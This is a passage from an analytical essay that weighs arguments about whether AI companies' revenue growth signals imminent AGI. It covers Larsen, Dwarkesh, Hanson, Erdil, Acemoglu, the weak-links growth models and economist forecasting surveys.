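However, estimates of present uplift differ widely. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks its result is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a present uplift of 4x implies an automated coder in 13 months, and 1.04x implies one in 44 months. Company accounts give present revenue much more precisely, but the revenue target is a guess.

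The discussion in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a suggestion that a better target would be AI revenue from coding overtaking the combined income of all software engineers. This would at least compare spending on AI with pay for the same kind of work. Total AI revenue also comes from customer service, legal research and many other uses that are weak evidence of whether AI can replace programmers.

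Some evidence suggests that revenue and AI's usefulness in AI research can diverge. The AI Futures Project has been comparing events with *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. According to an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, the group at one point estimated that AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the scenario's level, while the speed-up of AI software research from using AI was at only 17%. This speed-up is a broader measure than coding uplift, because research involves more than programming. Revenue has since overtaken the scenario. Part of the shortfall in the research speed-up arose because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Still, inferring the speed-up from revenue alone would have put it much closer to the scenario than the group estimated.

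Readers of the AI Futures Project raised two further doubts about the revenue method. One was that competition between several good models could hold revenue down however capable the models became, so low revenue would be a poor sign that the automated coder is far off. The other was that much of the revenue comes from corporate trials and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Anthropic's reported net revenue retention of about 900% gives some reason to doubt that trials explain much of it. That figure means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A firm that has increased its spending ninefold has probably moved beyond a trial, though it may still cut back later.

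The revenue, uplift and METR-based methods all gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. But the agreement is weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would be, because the same three people supplied the guesses for every method and fed them into the same model of AI progress. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, but acknowledge that they may still have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift estimates.

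### Whether the argument is circular

A critic compared Larsen's argument to forecasting that a puppy will soon be bigger than Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books, because it has doubled in size in a few weeks. The forecaster then concludes that the puppy is a mutant, since only a mutant could grow so large.

Larsen replied that we know puppies stop growing because we have seen many of them. We have no similar reason to expect AI's growth to stop early, since AI could in principle do everything that people do in the economy. The critic accepted this and said the real complaint was about the form of the argument. If a company can earn $10 trillion only by building AGI, then every future in which it earns that much includes AGI. Any reason to expect the revenue must therefore also be a reason to expect AGI, and the critic argued that Larsen should give that reason directly.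 Another reader already believed that the trend would break without AGI, and so found nothing new in the claim that an unbroken trend would mean AGI.

A calculation shows why the objection works. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance that AGI, if it comes, will bring some company to $10 trillion by then. If no company can get there without AGI:

chance of $10 trillion = 10% × 40% = 4%

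When Larsen points out that the revenue trend leads to $10 trillion, someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely can reply that the trend will almost certainly break. To give it a 50% chance of lasting, they would first have to raise their probability of AGI to at least 50%, and the extrapolation gives them no reason to do that.

But the objection applies only to future revenue. Growth that has already happened can be evidence in the ordinary way. Suppose that at the start of 2026 the same person thought Anthropic had a 50% chance of reaching an $80 billion run rate by the end of October if AGI was coming by the end of 2028, and a 10% chance if it was not. Anthropic did reach it, so the person's odds on AGI go from 10:90 to 50:90, a rise in probability from 10% to 36%. If they had instead thought the growth was 30% likely without AGI, their probability would rise only to 16%.

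This isn't circular, because neither calculation assumes that growth will continue. Larsen would need to show that growth like 2026's would be much less likely if AGI were still far away, and his two premises don't address that. You and Bye describe one way it could have happened without AGI being near. Coding agents became good enough to be widely useful in late 2025, and spending jumped, much as it did after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year before its growth slowed to 3x.

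The circularity also matters more at higher levels of revenue. Many people could believe that Anthropic will reach $1 trillion in revenue without believing in AGI, since they think a useful ordinary technology might earn that much. They can extrapolate to $1 trillion without assuming what Larsen wants to prove, but they will also see it as only weak evidence for AGI. If revenue reached $10 trillion within two years, most people would agree that something like AGI had arrived, so whether they forecast that much depends on whether they expect AGI.

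One of Larsen's defenders suggested dropping the word AGI. The argument is then only that, at the current rate of growth, Anthropic's models will take over large parts of the economy within a couple of years. The critic was happy with this version. It is no longer circular, and it is closer to the definition of transformative AI, which concerns effects on the economy. But it depends entirely on the growth continuing, which Larsen himself doubts.

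### What survives of the argument

Larsen's second premise needs a time limit. In the discussion of his argument, one participant said that AI only slightly better than today's might earn $10 trillion after spreading through the economy for another decade. A defender agreed, but said that earning $10 trillion by 2029 would require AI that could step into most professional jobs, because companies would not have had time to build products around weaker models and reorganise whole industries.

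This is a better argument than the original because it explains why fast growth would be evidence of greater ability. It also requires Anthropic's revenue to grow about eightfold a year, from $68 billion in mid-August 2026 to $10 trillion by the start of 2029. At its latest quarterly pace, revenue would reach $10 trillion almost a year later than that. If it doubled every year, it would take until 2033, which leaves much more time for ordinary adoption to explain the total.

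Growth well below that pace can still be evidence that models are improving. Most companies find one successful product and then slow down as its market fills. If AI revenue keeps multiplying after the market for coding agents has filled, the most likely reason is that newer models can do work that older ones couldn't. You and Bye treat each further year of rapid growth as this kind of evidence. If combined revenue triples again in the next year, they say, that will be the first of the six years needed.

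Larsen's dates are also supported by evidence unrelated to revenue. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is close to what Larsen means by AGI, and 2027 falls inside his window. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of reaching that point in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

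The biggest reason for the new forecast was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's revenue growth, however, had slowed since the spring. If METR is right, someone watching only revenue would have seen growth slow while AI was speeding up the research.

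Revenue will be a clearer test of Larsen's schedule by the end of 2027, when his line reaches $1 trillion. Anthropic's revenue would be about $550 billion by then if it grew 4.6x a year from the third quarter of 2026, and about $176 billion if it doubled each year. Even from $550 billion, it would have to grow eighteenfold in 2028 to reach $10 trillion on schedule.

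## The view that revenue is far too small for near-human AI

Dwarkesh starts from what employers pay people. His argument, published in December 2025, has four steps:

1. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so employers are clearly willing to pay sums of that size for this kind of work.
2. An AI that matched these workers would be easier to take on than a person.
3. Firms hire people all the time, so they would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on such an AI.
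4. They spend nowhere near that much, so the models are nowhere near as capable as the workers.

The comparison with hiring is meant to answer people who say that AI earns little because new technology takes time to spread. Dwarkesh calls that explanation "cope", an excuse for models that lack the necessary ability. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy straight away and that AGI could do so in the same way.

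Dwarkesh thinks the models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner he attended, a biologist said that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and every job includes hundreds of such tasks. People are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task they do. Six months earlier, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he guessed that if AI progress stopped, the models of the time would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

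He is sceptical only about the next few years. He expects AGI within a decade or two, and thinks it will change more than most people expect because billions of AI workers could pool everything they learn. In the earlier essay, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Dwarkesh admits that sceptics keep changing what they count as AGI, but he thinks some of this is justified. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It has the general understanding and reasoning that he once thought would be enough, yet AI companies still don't earn trillions of dollars. He concludes that his old definition of AGI was too narrow. He expects that by 2030 models will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but that something else will still be missing.

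People can reasonably change a definition of AGI that turned out to be wrong, but someone who changes the definition every time AI meets it can never lose the argument. A revenue threshold helps because "trillions of dollars" stays the same while ideas about intelligence change, though it is a good test only if AGI would earn trillions.

### From "not AGI" to "nowhere near"

One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that reasonable people with short timelines don't claim AGI is already here. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* raises the related objection that "we are not at AGI" is an entirely different claim from "slow adoption is an excuse".

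Dwarkesh's argument that the models are nowhere near human ability works only if revenue rises roughly in step with ability. His own essay gives a reason to doubt this. He says that white-collar work has O-ring dynamics, meaning that one bad step can ruin the whole product.

Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the job 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 82% of the time. An employer might pay very little for the first AI and a lot for the second, even if only a year of development separates them. Revenue could therefore stay low until shortly before AGI. Dwarkesh himself expects the impact to be "quite explosive" once models match the best people, who produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work.

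The same reader pointed out that revenue can also depend on products built around a model. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, took a lot of engineering to build, and without such tools Dwarkesh might have concluded that the best models were useless for programming.

### The size of the gap

Dwarkesh wrote that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or too small by a factor of 10,000. To check this, the table compares the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic with Anthropic's $40 trillion figure for the value of knowledge work. The last column gives the gap in orders of magnitude, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of $40 trillion to revenue.

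| Date | Combined run rate | Share of $40 trillion | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 0.016% | 3.8 |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 0.075% | 3.1 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 0.26% | 2.6 |
| Latest figures, autumn 2026 | $131 billion | 0.33% | 2.5 |

Four orders of magnitude would have been the right gap between combined revenue and the wage bill in 2024, when revenue passed $4 billion. For it to be right at the end of 2025, the wage bill would have to be $300 trillion, more than twice world output. Anthropic's $9 billion alone gives a closer figure of 3.6 orders. The mistake does little harm to the argument, since a gap of 1,300 times supports it almost as well.

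More importantly, the gap is closing. It shrank by 0.7 orders of magnitude in 2025 and by another 0.6 in 2026 up to the autumn. At 0.7 a year, it would disappear around the middle of 2030. This extrapolation has the same weaknesses as Larsen's, but the shrinking gap is a problem for Dwarkesh's argument. If the gap measures missing ability, the models have been catching up with human workers by a factor of more than four each year. If revenue grew because more firms adopted models that were already good enough, then slow adoption had been holding it back, which is the explanation he dismissed.

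His best answer is that coding is a special case. He made an exception for it in December, and coding agents seem to explain much of the growth since. In Dwarkesh's February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, he suggested to Amodei that models do well at programming because the existing code records much of what a new employee would have to learn. If he is right, revenue from other kinds of work is a better test of his argument than total revenue.

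Two of his other claims have held up less well. He wrote that models were becoming more useful only at the rate predicted by people with long timelines, but AI revenue has since overtaken the path in *AI 2027*, a scenario with very short timelines. His figure of "hundreds of billions" by 2030 also now looks low, since combined revenue will pass $1 trillion before the end of 2029 if it only doubles each year.

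In the February interview he repeated the argument, this time putting all human wages at $50 trillion. Amodei agreed that AGI does not exist yet, but said that even very capable AI would take time to spread through large firms. He thought AI as able as "a country of geniuses" could take one or two years, or possibly five, to earn trillions. He still found it hard to imagine the industry earning less than trillions by 2030, and thought existing methods might be enough to reach that level without human-like learning on the job. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in people believing this.

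By late summer, Dwarkesh expected far more revenue. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he talked to Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dwarkesh still thought the models were far from fully automating a white-collar job. But he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn well over $100 billion a year from each gigawatt of computing power by the end of 2027, unless something slowed AI progress or the release of new models.

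He also supposed that a leading company would have close to 20 gigawatts by then. If it used 40% of that to serve customers, which is Dylan Patel's estimate of the usual proportion, its revenue would be at least $800 billion a year. In December, Dwarkesh had expected revenue to lag well behind improvements in the models, but he now expected it to follow them closely.

### Whether AGI would earn anything like the wage bill

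Comparing revenue with wages assumes that firms would pay about as much for an AI's work as for a person's. What AI companies actually receive depends on the price:

AI revenue = wage bill × share of the work AI does × (price of AI work ÷ wage for the same work)

Suppose AI does 10% of knowledge work at a tenth of the wage cost. Employers used to pay people $4 trillion for this work, and now they pay AI companies $0.4 trillion. The other $3.6 trillion goes to the employers as profit or to their customers as lower prices. AI revenue is then 1% of the original wage bill for all knowledge work, even though AI does 10% of the work.

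At that price, today's $131 billion in revenue would pay for 3.3% of knowledge work. If AI automated 95% of knowledge work, which is roughly Dwarkesh's definition of AGI, it would earn $3.8 trillion. He would still be right that AGI would earn trillions, but present revenue would be too small by a factor of 29 instead of 305.

Dwarkesh's own figures suggest that a tenth of the human wage is a realistic price for AI work. He guesses that a gigawatt of computing could run about a million AI white-collar workers. According to Dylan Patel, a gigawatt usually costs $10–15 billion a year, so each AI worker would need $10,000–15,000 of computing a year, while a human might earn $100,000. If competition lowered AI companies' prices until they only just covered computing, AI work would cost 10–15% of the human wage.

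Amodei doesn't expect prices to fall that far, because few companies can afford to develop leading models. He compares the industry to a Cournot equilibrium, a textbook model in which each of a few firms decides how much to sell, knowing that selling more lowers the price. In the simplest version, with n identical firms and demand that rises in a straight line as the price falls:

price = (highest price any customer would pay + n × cost) ÷ (n + 1)

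If three firms compete, the most any buyer would pay for an AI worker is $100,000 a year, and supplying one costs $12,500, the price would be about $34,000 a year, or a third of the human wage. Competition from weaker models also limits the price. Dylan Patel says that anyone can rent chips, run the freely available Chinese model Kimi on them and earn more than the chips cost. The leading companies can charge much more only while their models are clearly better.

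The example also keeps the amount of work fixed. If legal advice cost a tenth as much and people bought ten times as much of it, spending on it wouldn't fall.

A shortage of chips would limit revenue in a different way. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have a little over five gigawatts each at the end of 2026. Using 40% of that to serve customers would take about four gigawatts in total, enough to run four million AI workers on Dwarkesh's estimate. Even if each matched a human worker and brought in $100,000 a year, the two companies would take in only $400 billion a year.

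On these numbers, AI would need about 400 gigawatts to do $40 trillion of work. The companies use a hundredth of that to serve customers, and they earn about a third as much from each gigawatt as they would if their models could work at human level. So the number of chips would account for a factor of 100 in the gap between revenue and the wage bill, and what the models can do on each chip would account for a factor of only about three.

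The result depends heavily on Dwarkesh's rough guess of a million workers per gigawatt. He thinks full AGI might earn many hundreds of billions of dollars per gigawatt, and at $500 billion per gigawatt the same chips would bring in $2 trillion. The companies could also use less computing for research, or rent more from others. Still, even human-level AI seems unlikely to earn most of the wage bill in its first year.

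Companies have to order computing a year or two in advance. This weakens a reply Dwarkesh could make, that companies with models that good would have built far more data centres. Amodei told him that Anthropic could not commit to $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027, because it would go bankrupt if revenue were only $800 billion. Anthropic therefore plans for hundreds of billions in revenue and accepts that it may have to turn customers away. If AGI arrived suddenly, its early revenue would depend on how many chips companies had ordered before anyone knew it was coming.

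While chips are scarce, AI companies or their suppliers can charge a lot, but only for a limited amount of work. When chips are plentiful, AI can do much more work, but strong competition lowers the price. The interviewer in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, gives the general rule that value goes to whatever is scarce. If AI labour becomes abundant, most of the gains will go to someone other than the companies selling it.

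Dylan Patel believes users already get most of the value AI creates. He says the trading firm Jane Street makes far more from the AI it buys than Anthropic profits from selling it, and that Meta gains more by using AI to improve its advertising than it pays for the models. He doesn't give figures for Jane Street or Meta.

In *The supply and demand of AI tokens*, he says that his own firm, SemiAnalysis, spends more than 25% as much on Claude Code as on salaries, and he describes one person using it to do the work of five to fifteen. If an employee does the work of five, the firm gets four extra workers' output for a quarter of one salary, or about 6% of what it would cost to hire them.

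These are an enthusiast's estimates, but they suggest another problem for Dwarkesh's view. If every employer of knowledge workers spent a quarter of its salary bill on AI, AI companies would earn $10 trillion a year while people still had their jobs. So revenue in the trillions might come from tools that make people more productive, even if no AI could replace them.

### Extrapolating the share of work automated so far

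The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to take much longer than Dwarkesh does. Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate* quotes a blog post in which he says every boom in automation brings predictions of mass unemployment, while machines keep displacing workers at a "pretty slow & steady rate". AI has automated only a tiny share of work, so if that share continues to grow at its past pace, full automation is centuries away. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a measure of progress.

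This extrapolation works only if progress comes in many small steps. Hanson argues that it usually does. As evidence, he notes that the most cited papers in any academic field receive only a small share of the field's citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from 1800 onwards.

Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If a single breakthrough could produce it at any time, it has a 1-in-200 chance of coming next year. If it instead needs thousands of small advances, it will take 200 years, give or take perhaps 10%, so the chance for next year is close to zero.

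Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, former Epoch AI researchers who founded a company to automate work, also expect AGI to take decades. But in Dwarkesh's interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil says they disagree with Hanson's extrapolation. They prefer to count the major abilities that AI still lacks. Over the previous decade, Besiroglu says, AI gained a major ability about once every three years, first playing complex games, then using language, then abstract reasoning. Each took roughly a thousandfold increase in the computing used for training. The missing abilities may include staying coherent over long projects, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as people do.

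Automation may have been limited so far because jobs require several abilities and AI still lacks some of them, which doesn't imply that automation will take centuries. Erdil points out that even travel agents spend little of their time booking flights, so an AI that can book flights doesn't replace them. If a type of job requires six abilities and AI has four, AI has automated none of those jobs, but it may automate nearly all of them once it gains the other two. Hanson could answer that jobs require different abilities, so some jobs should disappear early and the total number automated should still rise gradually.

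Nobody knows how many abilities are missing, which weakens the count. Besiroglu thinks training computation can grow by another three or four orders of magnitude before it takes up a considerable share of world output. At the past rate, that growth would be enough for only one more major ability. Erdil expects AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu a few years earlier.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, also tried extrapolating revenue. Jobs that people can do from home account for about $7.4 trillion of American wages a year. Multiplying this by four gives about $30 trillion for the world, which he lowered to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere can be done remotely. He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that level:

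- If it kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would take seven or eight years.
- If it kept growing by the same amount, about $80 billion a year, it would take 250 years.

He rejected the second result as far too pessimistic and assumed that growth would slow gradually, by about 30% each time revenue doubled. He separately estimated that the world might have enough computing power to match all human brains in about 20 years, which is also his median estimate for when remote work will be automated.

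Hanson's method has the same difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue grew from almost nothing to 0.33% of the value of knowledge work in the four years after ChatGPT's launch. If that share keeps growing linearly, it will reach 100% in about 1,200 years, but if it triples every year, it will get there in about five. The small share automated so far is compatible with either result.

Erdil's forecast also relies on Dwarkesh's assumption that AI able to do all remote work would earn as much as the people doing it now. If AI did the work for a tenth of the price, the revenue threshold would be $2 trillion, and revenue doubling every year would reach it more than three years sooner.

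Erdil expected revenue per chip to stay about the same until AI had automated much of the economy. Dylan Patel's figures suggest this may be partly wrong. OpenAI once earned less from serving GPT-4 than it spent on the computing, which typically costs $10–15 million per megawatt. Anthropic has since earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. But new chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation, so revenue per unit of computing may not have grown much.

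Besiroglu said that OpenAI reaching $100 billion in revenue, which he gave about a 40% chance, would not change his mind much. He said $500 billion, ten times OpenAI's latest run rate, would change it "quite a lot".

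## The view that large revenue is what an ordinary technology would earn

Walmart's revenue is more than the $500 billion that would change Besiroglu's mind. Toyota, which the critic of Larsen's $100 billion figure also mentioned, has revenue of about $330 billion. Neither company is close to AGI.

Yarrow Bouchard extends this point to AI companies in a question about narrow AI. Investors and financial analysts know how fast AI revenue has grown, but Bouchard says in the discussion under Schubert's post that most of them either expect a useful product or suspect a bubble, and that only a small minority expect AGI soon.

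Bouchard objects to extrapolating a trend without knowing its cause, and gives the American sandwich chain Jersey Mike's as another example. Its sales grew from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. At that rate they would exceed the present US economy in about 60 years (Bouchard mistakenly says 30). Extrapolating the sales of any business that grows faster than the economy eventually gives an absurd total, so an absurd total can't be a sign of AGI.

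### Retailers, smartphones and the internet

One reply is that Walmart mostly captures spending that would have happened anyway. If its sales doubled next year, other shops would probably lose about as much as it gained. AI companies sell something that hardly existed four years ago, so their revenue is better evidence that customers have found a new use for their money. The difference is real, but some AI revenue also replaces other spending, as when a firm buys AI instead of hiring a contractor.

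The reply doesn't work for smartphones or the internet, which did create new kinds of spending. Josh You puts the annual revenue of the leading companies in those industries at around $1 trillion. He doesn't explain how he counted it, though Alphabet's $400 billion in revenue, mostly from online advertising, makes the figure believable for the internet. Neither technology brought anything like a tenfold rise in economic growth.

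Josh You thinks language models will be much bigger than either, unless a catastrophe or a worldwide moratorium on AI intervenes. In May 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's growth had already "ruled out" the idea that language models are simply the next technology of that kind. That claim was too strong. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic is $131 billion and has to grow more than sevenfold to reach $1 trillion. That would take three years if it doubled each year, but about nine if it grew 25% a year. When he wrote, Anthropic's revenue had recently grown by half in about a month, and its growth has since slowed a great deal.

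He may still be right about the size of the industry. But AI could earn three times as much as the smartphone industry, and its revenue would still equal only about 2.5% of world output. He says the revenue strongly suggests that transformative AI is near, but he doesn't claim that it proves this.

Another reader of Larsen's argument asked whether tractors would have counted as AGI for people in the Middle Ages. Most people then worked on the land, so a machine that did most farm work would have seemed to do nearly everything. When such machines came, people moved to other jobs, and farm machinery is now a small part of the economy. A technology can take over most of today's work without being able to do the work people move to. AGI, by definition, could also do most of that new work, so the comparison applies only if AI stays narrow.

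### Two per cent growth through earlier inventions

Many economists expect AI to have modest effects because earlier inventions did not raise long-run growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electric light, the car, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an essay in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

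Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%. On that reading, AI would be the next in the series, and it could earn a great deal while growth stayed about the same. This is a good reason to start from a low estimate. It helps less in deciding whether AI belongs in the series, because none of the earlier inventions could do most of the thinking that goes into making further inventions.

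### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, circulated the best-known low estimate in April 2024 and published it in a journal as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of the economy affect the whole:

productivity gain = share of work affected × average cost saving on that work

If a tenth of the economy's work becomes 20% cheaper, for instance, the whole economy becomes 2% more productive. Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of the AI available by 2023:

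- AI could affect about 20% of American work, weighted by pay.
- Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work.
- AI would cut the labour cost of this work by 27%, the average from two experiments. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 15.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a gain of 0.71% in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year estimate to less than 0.55%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Many other tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success for AI to learn from.

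Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) described an increase in productivity growth of 0.71 percentage points a year as plausible, ten times Daron Acemoglu's estimate. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at about 0.7 points a year.

The formula's result depends heavily on what AI can do. If firms used AI for all of the 20% of work in Acemoglu's first input, and it cut the labour cost of that work by 80%, the gain would be about 9% over ten years. This example is hypothetical, but models have improved enough since 2023 that his inputs can't be a good guide to the next decade.

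*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. If AI helped many fields of research make discoveries by using more computing, that alone might double productivity growth. We could learn little about this effect from AI making existing tasks cheaper.

Even the larger estimates are far from transformative. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Growth that much faster than today's would be a historic boom, but still far below 20–30% a year.

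Revenue provides a rough check on Acemoglu's ten-year estimate of a 0.71% gain in the US economy, which is worth about $220 billion a year. In his framework, this is what users save after paying for the AI. If American users save one dollar beyond the price for every dollar they spend, and account for half of all AI revenue, worldwide revenue of $440 billion a year would match his estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic would reach that in less than two years if their revenue kept doubling annually. So the estimate could prove too low long before AI revenue looked unusual compared with smartphone revenue.

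### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth could be slow even if AI becomes powerful, because output depends on its "weak links", the tasks that remain slow or expensive after machines have taken over the rest. For example, computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Suppose a firm fits kitchens. Each kitchen takes 20 hours of desk work and 40 hours of work on site. With 20 desk workers and 40 fitters, all working 40 hours a week, the firm completes 40 kitchens a week.

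Now AI makes the desk work ten times faster, so it takes two hours per kitchen. If the spare desk workers retrain as fitters, the firm can complete 57 kitchens a week, 43% more than before. If AI makes the desk work instant, the firm completes 60, or 50% more. No further improvement in the AI can raise output above that, because each kitchen still takes 40 hours on site. If the desk workers can't retrain, the firm still completes only 40.

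Windows on Theory gives the general formula for the case where workers can move, simplified from work by another economist, Benjamin Jones:

output multiple = 1 ÷ (share that stays hard + share automated ÷ speed-up)

For the kitchens this is 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 10), or 1.43.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to the whole economy. They ask what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, so no workers move. Producers can make up for scarce tasks only partly, by using more of the abundant ones. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily they can do this. At zero they can't do it at all, and at one or above, an infinite amount of one task would make total output infinite. If the tasks that AI takes over make up a share s of the economy's costs:

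output multiple = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table gives the results for software (about 2% of American GDP), all cognitive work (a third, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate), and 95% of the economy.

| σ | Free software (2%) | Free cognitive work (33%) | 95% of the economy free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01x | 1.19x | 3.6x |
| 0.5 | 1.02x | 1.5x | 20x |
| 0.75 | 1.06x | 3.4x | 8,000x |

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. On that assumption, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only 19% larger, which is about eight years of ordinary growth. At 0.75, the economy would more than triple. So the formula alone doesn't show that AI's effects would be modest. That depends on how well producers could work around the remaining tasks in an economy very different from today's. The 19% figure also leaves out the extra output from office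 workers who take up other jobs, and any effect of free cognitive work on research.

Their full model does include research and the gradual automation of more tasks. If machines keep improving at their past rate across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The fast case starts at 4.2% a year, about twice actual growth, so the economy is not on that path so far.

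The model relies on estimates of which tasks machines have already taken over. Jones and Tonetti got these by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, which would be transformative by Cotra's definition. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey says economists and AI researchers differ largely because economists treat such bottlenecks as serious limits on growth.

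Weak links also limit what AI companies can earn, because in the model a task's share of total spending falls towards zero as the task becomes abundant. Anyone who accepts this model should therefore be surprised if AI's share of spending keeps rising after AI work has become cheap and plentiful.

### What economists expect if AI becomes very capable

Schubert gives the revenue trend more weight than the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They also surveyed 401 members of the public.

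All respondents forecast the American economy under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can shorten years of research to months or days and surpass every freelance programmer, customer service agent and paralegal. Robots can help in any home or factory. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today, but respondents judged for themselves how quickly firms would adopt it. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

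| Group | Growth in the late 2040s, all scenarios considered | Growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress | Range for the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The first two columns of percentages are medians. The range runs from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

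The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises the economists' reasons. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and political instability to hold growth back. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

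Schubert's objection that the economists hadn't thought the question through has some force. But respondents took eight hours on average and wrote out their reasons, and Karger and colleagues had recruited nearly all of the economists for their work on AI, growth or technology. The AI experts have presumably thought about powerful AI more than most people, and their median was still only 5.3%. A better reason for caution is that only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. Bouchard, whose view the results support, doesn't rely much on such surveys either, because small changes in wording can change the answers enormously.

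The weak-links formula offers another test of the economists' answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. With σ at 0.3, AI would have to make about 41% of the economy's tasks free to produce that gain. In the rapid scenario, AI can do most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists must therefore expect firms to leave much of that ability unused for 20 years, or expect other problems to cancel out much of the gain. Either is possible, but their forecast is even more cautious than weak links alone would justify, so Schubert may be partly right.

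The survey also suggests that higher revenue wouldn't resolve the disagreement about long-run growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts' growth forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. An economist could therefore accept that revenue shows rapid progress and barely change their growth forecast.

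### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, brought many of these ideas together in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to change the economy a great deal, but over decades.

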